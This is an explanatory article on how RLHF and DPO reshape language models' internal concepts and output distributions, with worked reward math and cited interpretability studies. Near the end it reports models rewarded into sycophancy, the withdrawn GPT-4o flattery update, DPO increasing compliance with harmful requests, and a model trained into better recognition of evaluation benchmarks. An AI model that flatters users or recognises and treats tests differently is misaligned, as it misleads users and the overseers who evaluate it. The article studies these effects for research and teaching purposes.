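# How reinforcement learning from human feedback changes what a language model gives weight to and how it relates concepts

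## What do "important" and "related" mean inside a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, using people's judgements of which answers are better. By the time RLHF begins, the model has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and has usually been trained on example answers too. To study what RLHF does, researchers have to separate its effects from those of the other training and define what counts as an effect. People often say that RLHF makes some concepts "more important" to a model, or that it links concepts that were not "related" before. Each of these words can refer to several facts about a network, which researchers measure in different ways and which need not occur together.

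### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Text is generated by repeatedly choosing one of these tokens, adding it to the end, and running the model again. In pretraining, the model is trained to make this prediction on existing text, usually 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF.

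The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer it. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. It outputs George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a list in a document might. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model made from Llama 3.1, answers the same prompt with a full sentence about Bush and the dates of his two terms. Both outputs contain the right name, but the extra training changed what comes after it.

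Post-training means any training that follows pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or, very often now, another AI picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In RLHF, the original version, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict those picks. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, while staying close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check whether the answer is right.

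The usual order is still SFT, then preference training, then RLVR, but the proportions have changed so much that "post-training" and "RLHF" are no longer near-synonyms. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the changes. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 example answers, a reward model built on comparisons, and then RLHF. Tülu 3, in 2024, used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, and finished with RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, in 2025, started with 100,000 or more samples of worked reasoning, followed by a long stretch of RLVR, another round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, and a last round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with preference rewards. By 2026 several developers were training a set of specialist models and merging their skills into one. Lambert's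 2026 talk reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

A common experiment compares a base model with the finished chat model made from it, the instruct model. Any difference between them reflects the whole sequence of training stages, so attributing it to human feedback is a guess. Researchers can better isolate the effect of each stage when the developer publishes the model as it stood after each one, as with the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 of these saved versions, all descended from one base model. One line went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn, and six other versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. But the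 SFT stage of the Instruct line started from a model that had already been through SFT on reasoning examples, so comparing the base model with the Instruct model after SFT measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT.

### Activations, features and directions

A trained network's parameters are numbers that stay fixed while people use it, and its activations are numbers it computes for each text. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a list of activations called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to its values. One component of the layer brings in information from other tokens, and another transforms what is already there.

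Most numbers in the list don't stand for a single concept. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe single units that respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. A popular explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have numbers, so concepts have to share them. Researchers therefore look for patterns spread over many numbers. A pattern that tracks a concept is called a feature, and a direction is such a pattern written as a vector.

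A toy example shows how to find a direction for a concept such as truth. Suppose a network has only two activations per token, and they average (1, 1) over many true statements and (−1, −1) over many false ones. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (2, 2), a candidate "truth direction". To score a new statement, we multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add the results. True statements score 4 on average, and false ones −4. A statement with activations (3, −1) scores 6 − 2 = 4, the same as the average true statement, even though its second activation matches the average for false statements.

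In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this with statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", using Llama 2 models, which have thousands of activations per token. True and false statements separated clearly. A single direction is still a simplification. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that classifiers fitted to affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They also found that truth takes up at least two dimensions, one of which tracks whether the statement contains a negation. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

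### Encoded, active, used

"Important" can refer to three separate claims about a concept. Suppose a model has a direction that tracks "the writer is a young child", and an accountant asks it for a spreadsheet formula. The concept is encoded, because the network can represent it, but it is not active, because the activations for this text have almost no component along that direction.

Suppose someone types, "I'm seven, what is 6 times 4?" and the concept becomes active. The model writes "24", and would have written the same if a researcher had removed that direction from its activations. The concept is then active but not used for this answer. Later the same child asks why Grandad died. If removing the direction changes the reply from a gentle one to a paragraph on heart failure, the model was using the concept.

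Post-training could act at any of these points. It might create a direction that the base model lacked, or make an existing direction respond to weaker evidence that the user is a child, such as a spelling mistake. It might also leave the direction and its activity unchanged but alter how later layers use it, so that the model adds praise to the answer "24". These changes look alike from the outside because in each case the model treats children differently. "Salience" is a useful word for how readily a concept becomes active and how strongly the model uses it, as long as it isn't taken to imply conscious attention.

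### Three meanings of "related"

The simplest meaning of "related" is geometric. It is measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. In the toy network, a direction of (2, 0) for "sounds familiar" would lie at 45 degrees to the truth direction, a cosine of about 0.71, so a push along one would also be a partial push along the other. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare the truth direction in a base model with the one in models post-trained from it. Another measure is correlation, meaning how often two features are active in the same texts. The two measures can differ. Features for "Paris" and "fashion" might often be active together even if their directions are at right angles.

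The angle between two directions has to be interpreted carefully, because each direction is estimated from particular sentences. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements for "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter version, both kinds of statement shared one direction. The smaller model's activations probably mostly reflect some other pattern, rather than truth itself, that goes with truth in one set of sentences and against it in another, as Marks and Tegmark suggest for such cases. Their example is the close association between "Beijing" and "China", which holds whether or not the sentence contains "not". The angle between two estimated truth directions may therefore depend more on that other pattern than on truth.

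Relatedness can also mean which concept a word brings up. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and the rest of the sentence normally makes clear which. When it doesn't, a model trained on thousands of customer-service chats might favour the financial meaning. This could happen without any change in the directions for the two meanings or the angle between them.

Finally, two behaviours are related if training on one changes the other. For example, a model rewarded for warmth may also agree with its users more often. Establishing this requires training the model on one behaviour and measuring whether the other changes, which a snapshot of activations can't show. The two may change together because their directions overlap inside the network, or because the people who compared answers favoured ones that had both qualities.

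### The tools, and what each can establish

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. If it does well on new texts, the activations contain information about that property, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a small network. The network takes three numbers, say 2, 3 and 4, and computes three intermediate results: the sum of the first two (5), the sum of all three (9), and the last number alone (4). It outputs the second result, 9, and ignores the others. A probe can recover the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but changing that 5 to any other value would not change the output.

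Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In the toy network above, the statement at (3, −1) has a component of (1, 1) along the truth direction. Subtracting that component leaves (2, −2), which scores zero. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) made this kind of removal into a general method. It found, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), that how well a probe performs does not correlate with how much the property matters to the model's task. Since any damage might hurt performance, a good removal test includes a control in which the researcher deletes the same number of directions at random. It also needs a task that a model can solve only with the property in question, and a model that solves it well, according to *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical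 Number* (2022). Even then, negative results are weak evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold the same information in a second place, so unchanged behaviour does not prove that the model had no use for it. A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent.

A *sparse autoencoder* finds candidate features without researchers having to specify them first, as they must with a probe. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few entries from a large dictionary, which often has tens of thousands. Each entry is a candidate feature, and people or other language models label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the autoencoder as a set of unlabeled probes and warns that the set may be incomplete. According to Barez and colleagues, when researchers use the tool to compare a model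 before and after training, an entry that appears only in the later model may be an old feature whose direction has rotated, and current methods cannot tell this from a new one.

The labels describe what activates a feature, which can be a poor guide to what the feature does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 that responds strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no notable effect, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had no such tie to the words that activate it, but turning it up produced fluent sentences about hair. Arad and colleagues scored thousands of features on how well they detect input and how well they drive output, and found that few did well on both. Features that detect input were common in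 early layers, and features that drive output were common in late ones.

A feature that affects the output may affect it differently in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. Few features pushed those scores in a consistent direction. Features tied to operations such as copying an earlier word had especially scattered effects, which makes sense because the word to copy is different each time. A claim that a model uses a concept is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the model uses the concept for.

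*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then ran the model with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, saved the activations, and copied them into the Chicago run one place at a time. Most copies had little effect, but those at a few places, including the end of the sentence and its full stop, shifted the answer towards "TRUE". This is causal evidence that something at those places affects the answer. It doesn't show what that something is or how the network computed it, and the result depends on the pair of texts chosen. Du and colleagues also copy activations between a base model and its post-trained version to see whether one model can use the other's activations.

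*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. In the toy network, adding (2, 2) to the average false statement at (−1, −1) gives (1, 1), the average true one. Marks and Tegmark did this with the 13-billion-parameter model, using truth directions derived from statements about cities to change whether it labeled statements about Spanish words true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. Two directions that were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements had very different effects: the one from a standard probe (logistic regression) scored 0.13, while the difference between the true and false averages scored 0.77.

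So steering can separate directions that probing cannot. But it shows what a direction can do when someone pushes on it, which may differ from what it does in normal use, and the push can move other features too. In the same experiment, Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from text that contained no facts, only likely and unlikely word endings. This direction scored 0.70, nearly as high as the one built from true and false statements, even though probes trained on the same text were poor at telling true statements from false ones overall. Marks and Tegmark tentatively suggest that this is because the true Spanish statements are almost always the probable ones too.

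## How does a preference signal change a model's outputs?

In RLHF, the preference signal starts with a person reading two answers to the same prompt and picking one. Suppose the prompt is "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and a model, after SFT, has only three possible answers. It writes "Yes." (the bare answer) 70% of the time, "It freezes well for about a month." (the storage answer) 25% of the time, and "It freezes well, but cool it quickly first, because bacteria grow in warm rice." (the safety answer) 5% of the time. Raters mostly like the safety answer best and the bare answer least. Fitting a reward to their choices and then training the model against that reward changes the three probabilities.

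### From choices to a reward

Raters choose between answers and don't score them, so the reward model has to infer scores from choices. It usually does this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. The formula assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

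Only the difference between the two scores matters, because dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A gap of 0 means raters split evenly, a gap of 1 means 73% prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88% do. If the bare, storage and safety answers score 0, 1 and 2, then 73% of raters would choose the safety answer over the storage answer, and 88% would choose it over the bare one.

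*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers often build the reward model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number to a copy of the SFT model. They then train it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. Suppose the untrained reward model scores the safety answer 0.2 and the storage answer 0.5, and a rater picks the safety answer. The model's predicted probability of that choice was σ(0.2 − 0.5), or 43%. Training raises the first score and lowers the second, with a gradient proportional to the remaining 57%. Over many comparisons, the gap between the scores settles near the value that predicts how often raters choose each answer.

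The resulting score combines the preferences of people who disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two earlier RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is about 0.4, whether every rater is slightly unsure or 60% firmly prefer one answer and 40% firmly prefer the other. The score also reflects anything else that correlates with raters' choices, including qualities that nobody meant to reward.

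### From a reward to a new probability

The simplest way to use the reward would be to train the model to maximize its average reward. In the rice example, the model would then give the safety answer every time, because any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse onto the top-scoring answer would happen even with a sound reward and good exploration during training.

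RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the SFT model. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new model writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the new model for moving away from the old one. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.

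With β = 1, leaving the rice model alone gives an average reward of 0.35 and no penalty. Always giving the safety answer earns a reward of 2, but the penalty is log(1/0.05), or about 3, so the total is −1. The best distribution lies in between, and there is an exact formula for it:

new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

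| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old × exp(reward) | New, β = 1 | New, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Storage | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Safety | 0.05 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

With β = 1, the fourth column adds up to 1.75, which is Z. Dividing each entry by Z gives the new probabilities. The average reward is now 0.81 and the penalty is 0.25, which leaves 0.56. The bare answer is still the most common because the safety answer started with a much lower probability. Halving β squares each factor, which makes the safety answer the most common.

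A language model generates an answer one token at a time, so these changes must appear in its next-token probabilities. The storage and safety answers both begin with "It". The probability of opening with that word is initially 30% and rises to 60% with β = 1, even though the reward is for advice at the end of the answer.

The proof that this formula is the best solution is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out a version of it. Write target(y) for the right-hand side of the formula. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

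r(y) = β log(target(y)/old(y)) + β log Z

Now substitute this for the reward in the quantity to maximise. The old probabilities cancel, leaving

β log Z − β × KL(new model ‖ target)

Training can't change the first term, which depends only on the starting model, the rewards and β. The second term is never above zero and reaches zero only when the new model equals the target, so the target is the unique best solution.

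Others had derived this solution before 2022, but Korbak and colleagues drew attention to its interpretation as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The starting model is the prior belief and exp(r/β) is the evidence. On this reading, RLHF with a KL penalty changes the probabilities of outputs the model could already produce, and without the penalty it would be a search for the single highest-reward answer rather than an update.

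Dividing one new probability by another cancels Z, so the new odds between two answers are the old odds times exp(reward gap/β). An answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Real networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice what matters is how small that probability is. If the reward is a sum of scores for several qualities, each quality multiplies the odds by its own factor. For example, if helpfulness multiplies an answer's odds by 3 and a cheerful tone multiplies them by 2, an answer with both has its odds multiplied by 6. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses this to describe a reward as a product of classifiers, one per concept, assuming the concepts are statistically independent.

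### DPO: the same solution without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the rearranged formula works in both directions. Given a reward, it determines the best model. Given a model and its starting point, it determines the reward for which that model would be best, apart from the term β log Z. That term is the same for every answer to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences between answers, so it drops out. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B becomes

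σ(β log(new(A)/old(A)) − β log(new(B)/old(B)))

DPO trains the language model directly to make this number high for the answer that the rater chose. In the rice example with β = 1, the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is −0.56 for the bare answer, 0.44 for the storage answer and 1.44 for the safety answer. Each value is 1 higher than the one before, so the gaps are the same as those between the original rewards.

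At the start of DPO the new and old models are identical, so the predicted chance that the chosen answer is preferred is 50% for every pair. Each step then raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger for pairs that the model's implied rewards rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text. With the weighting, DPO did better than PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, at controlling the sentiment of text, and matched or beat it at summaries and single-turn dialogue. The largest models in these tests had 6 billion parameters.

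However, RLHF keeps sampling and scoring new answers from the model as it changes, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. DPO's loss also constrains only the relative probability of the two answers in each pair. Suppose a rater chooses the storage answer over the bare one. The loss would improve even if the storage answer's probability fell from 0.25 to 0.20, as long as the bare answer's fell proportionally more, say from 0.70 to 0.05. The remaining 0.75 would go to the safety answer, which the rater never saw. In a real model, it could go to any other answer.

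### Why outputs narrow

The KL penalty is partly meant to preserve variety, but it preserves very little when β is small. With β = 0.1, the safety answer would have a probability above 99.9%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the loss of variety follows from the objective itself and would occur even if training worked perfectly. The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. They also point out that answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, so lowering β doesn't help a rare good answer catch up with a common one that has the same reward.

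Disagreement among raters can disappear from a model's outputs in the same way. Suppose a model produces two jokes equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the first. With β = 1, the trained model produces the first joke 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, training raises the 3-to-2 odds to the tenth power, so the model produces the first joke 98% of the time and the joke that 40% of raters prefer only 2% of the time.

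Another cause may lie in what raters like. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour familiar, predictable text, as psychologists have found in other settings, and that this "typicality bias" enters the reward. They represent it by adding a multiple α of the answer's old log-probability:

r(y) = true reward(y) + α log old(y)

Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the added term into old(y) to the power α/β. The formula already contains one factor of old(y), so the result is

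new(y) ∝ old(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Any exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. If α and β are both 0.5, the exponent is 2. If the three rice answers are equally good, their probabilities would stay at 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 without the bias, but squaring and rescaling them gives about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005. If the true rewards are instead 0, 1 and 2, an unbiased reward would give about 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, but the biased reward gives about 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, so the bias cancels most of the safety answer's gain.

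To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more predictable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was more predictable by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

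These results show that predictability and rated helpfulness are correlated, but matching answers on correctness doesn't control for their other merits. A clear, well-organised answer is probably easier to predict than a muddled one, and raters have good reason to prefer it. Some of the estimated α may therefore reflect true reward. The second test in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same weakness. In that test, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. GPT-4 made the choices in one of the four datasets, so that part of the result doesn't measure human preference.

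The estimates also can't be used directly in the exponent. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the regression used the average per token, which is 200 times smaller for a 200-token answer. The derivation also treats the base model as the starting point, though RLHF normally starts from the SFT model. Working with the odds is safer, and it shows that even a mild preference could have a large effect when β is small. If a reward model learned the 1.42 ratio exactly, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more typical answer by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33.

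Variety does fall in practice. Zhang and colleagues followed the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 through its training stages and scored how much its answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The score was 22.5% for the base model and 5.3% after DPO. Asking for several answers with a probability attached to each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities", brought the score back to about 15%. In creative writing, this method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 across a range of models. A small test with US states suggests that the recovered variety reflects patterns in web text. The probabilities that GPT-4.1 stated for the states were much closer to how often web text mentions them than its one-at-a-time answers were (a KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.54). Much of the variety is evidently still available after training, but an ordinary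 request doesn't bring it out.

Preference training may not account for all of that fall from 22.5% to 5.3%, since SFT came in between. Studies that separate the stages have produced conflicting results. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, for 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reports that *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* identifies SFT as a major site of the loss.

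Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment helps explain the disagreement. They had successive versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories on ten prompts, then measured how predictable the stories were to a base model from the other family. SFT made OLMo-2's stories 9.2% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 24.9% less, and DPO didn't reduce this further. But when they measured predictability with each family's own fully trained model, the stories became still more predictable after DPO. Apparently, SFT made the writing more predictable to any model, and DPO moved it towards a style particular to its model family. Predictability isn't quite the same as lack of variety, because a model could write many different stories that are all easy to predict.

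The effect of SFT also depends on the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT can move a model's diversity towards that of its target data, whether the model starts out too varied or too uniform. Narrow examples will therefore produce a narrow model before any preference signal is used. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* mentions an example in which Hamilton and Mimno traced a model's habit of writing about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

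The AI judges that make many preference comparisons may not share the human bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini also asked each version of their models which of two stories was better. By their best estimates, training increased the models' preference for the predictable story by less than one percentage point, but it made them more sensitive to the length and order of the stories. These are small models judging very short fiction, so larger judges could behave differently.

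### What the formula leaves out

A real training run may never reach the ideal distribution that the formula gives for a prompt. For example, if an answer starts with a probability of one in a million and has a reward of 10, and every other answer has a reward of 0, then with β = 0.5 its new probability should be 99.8%. But reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes, and the model would have a 90% chance of never writing this one in 100,000 attempts at the prompt. Real training runs make far fewer attempts per prompt.

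Training also usually stops before it reaches the ideal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training once the model had moved a set distance from its starting point. When training stops early, the final probabilities depend on when the developer stopped it as well as on β.

A network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly, in which case the result depends on how training measures the mismatch. As Lambert explains, SFT penalises a model for giving low probability to anything in the example data, which encourages it to cover everything. The RLHF objective penalises it only for what it does write, so a model that tells one of two equally good jokes perfectly and never tells the other receives little penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this asymmetry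 as the reason a model trained with a small β can collapse onto a few answers when it can't represent the ideal distribution. This narrowing adds to any already present in the ideal distribution.

Although PPO and DPO have the same ideal solution, they can shift a model's answers in different directions when they learn from the same choices. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models with each on the same preference dataset and classified the stance of their answers to contested questions. On climate change, PPO raised the average probability of a supportive stance by 0.20, mostly by making neutral answers less likely. DPO raised it by 0.01 and shifted 0.10 from neutral to opposed. Bhatia and colleagues regard changes of this size as small, and differences in training settings may account for some of the gap.

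The formula also does not describe anything inside the network. The same new probabilities could come from a new feature or from a change in how the model uses an old one.

Finally, the formula treats every prompt separately, so the ideal answers to a question about rice depend only on the rewards for answers to that question. But a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that favours safety advice about rice may also change what it writes about chicken or ladders. Bhalla and colleagues demonstrated this with Llama 3.1 8B. They picked a trait, such as cheerfulness, formality or overconfidence, and rewrote the example answers for 5% of the SFT prompts to display it. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they made new pairs in which the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The trained models showed the traits on two separate sets of prompts, though at different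 rates. Because both training stages included the trait, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the spread came from the preference pairs alone.

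## Which features of an answer does the reward end up favouring?

In the rice example, raters preferred the safety answer, but their choices don't record why. That answer is longer than the other two, contains a warning, gives a reason and mentions bacteria. A reward model trained on many such choices will favour any property that helps it predict them, including properties that raters didn't want but that tend to accompany what they did want.

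### One score, many properties

With the reward written as a product of concept classifiers, as Bhalla and colleagues propose, the logarithm of the ideal model's formula is a sum:

log new(y) = log old(y) + (1/β) × (log c₁(y) + log c₂(y) + …) + constant

Each c is a score for how clearly answer y shows one concept, such as accuracy or length. Suppose nobody meant to reward length, but the length classifier gives 0.6 to the safety answer and 0.3 to the storage answer. With β = 1, this term alone doubles the odds of the safety answer over the storage answer. With β = 0.1, it multiplies those odds by about 1,000.

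The assumption that the concepts are independent matters here. If every chosen answer that contains a table also contains bold type, many ways of dividing the preference between the two fit the data equally well, so the comparisons can't determine how much is due to each.

Bhalla and colleagues used formatting to study what happens when concepts overlap. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on Dolci, the preference dataset used for the Olmo 3 models, which made its answers more heavily formatted. They then repeated the training, each time trying to stop the model from learning one of five habits: bold type, long dashes, emoji, horizontal lines or tables. One method was to subtract a score for the unwanted habit from the reward. The other four habits generally became rarer too.

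Part of the reason was that a probe trained to recognise one kind of formatting often detected formatting in general. Features from a sparse autoencoder had fewer side effects but reduced the formatting less, perhaps because the autoencoder had split "bold type" into several narrower features and the experiment used only one. A developer who lists "bold type" and "tables" as separate terms in the reward may therefore be separating things that the model learns largely as one style.

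### Auditing a preference dataset

Ideally, a developer would know what a dataset rewards before training on it. Bhalla and colleagues developed two ways to search for concepts that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, and applied them to the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci. Dolci's labels come from heuristics and automated judging, so the audit shows what this pipeline rewards but little about what human raters prefer.

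The first search looks for contrasts across the whole dataset. It uses a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 entries, trained on the activations of the model after SFT. A single entry can be very narrow, so the researchers group entries that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 clusters. One of these covers Jewish and Christian scripture, doctrine and worship.

They then sort the preference pairs into 512 groups by which clusters are active in the two answers combined. This step ignores the labels. Grouping the pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected answers would have made a later test for such differences circular.

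Next, each pair gets a score for each cluster. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score is the average of its features' values. If four features in a cluster of ten pass the threshold only in the chosen answer, and one passes it only in the rejected answer, the score is (4 − 1)/10, or 0.3.

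Finally, the researchers compare a cluster's average score within one group of pairs with its average in the rest of the dataset. Comparing the score with zero would be misleading, because chosen answers might be longer throughout the dataset and therefore activate more features of every kind. They keep a result only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data.

The second search finds prompts that strongly activate a given cluster, then checks how the chosen and rejected answers to those prompts differ. The type of prompt matters for a behaviour such as refusal. A count across the whole dataset might show that chosen answers are more often refusals, which is desirable for dangerous requests but undesirable for ordinary requests for advice.

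To test these predictions, Bhalla and colleagues had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured which clusters became more or less active. The first search's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). The second search's accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58), partly because many of its prompt clusters make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from the training dataset, so these figures don't measure how well either search would predict behaviour on other kinds of request.

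### What Dolci rewards

The first search found many pairs in which the chosen answer complies with an unsafe request. The table gives each model's average rate of harmful responses on several safety tests and the share of harmless requests it answered. Tülu 3 70B was trained on its own preference dataset instead of Dolci. For the "5% dropped" columns, the researchers first removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one.

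| Model | Harmful: SFT | Harmful: DPO | Harmful: DPO, 5% dropped | Harmless answered: SFT | Harmless answered: DPO | Harmless answered: DPO, 5% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% |

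DPO made all four models more willing to answer both harmless and harmful requests. This looks like a single reward term against refusing that applied to every request. The effect of dropping pairs is better evidence than the audit because it comes from changing the data and retraining the model. Removing just 5% of the Dolci pairs, about 13,000, brought harmful responses back to the SFT level or below, while the models kept at least some of their greater willingness to answer harmless requests.

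The second search found stranger effects. One group of prompts asked for help on sensitive subjects, such as the stigma of unemployment, and the chosen answers included more web links. After DPO, the model's answers to 100 such prompts contained 412 broken links, up from 37. Another group asked which dataset would suit a research project. The rejected answer might only name the right dataset, while the chosen one also described its contents. When the researchers later described benchmarks without naming them, the SFT model identified 8% and the DPO model 25%. Training the model to prefer fuller explanations had apparently also made it better at recognising tests that researchers might use to evaluate it.

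These narrower habits were harder to remove. Deleting 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links, 3.75% of the dataset, only reduced the number of dead links from 412 to 354. Dolci also rewarded toilet-humour fan fiction, often in pairs where the rejected answer was a refusal. Ordinary DPO raised the model's score for this genre from 3.26 to 3.87, and DPO without the pairs that mentioned flatulence still raised it to 3.83. The SFT data contained more of these stories, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that other preference pairs had strengthened the habit by rewarding something related to it.

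### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-known example of a feature that raters reward without being asked to. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found from human preference data that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the reward that limited sycophancy.

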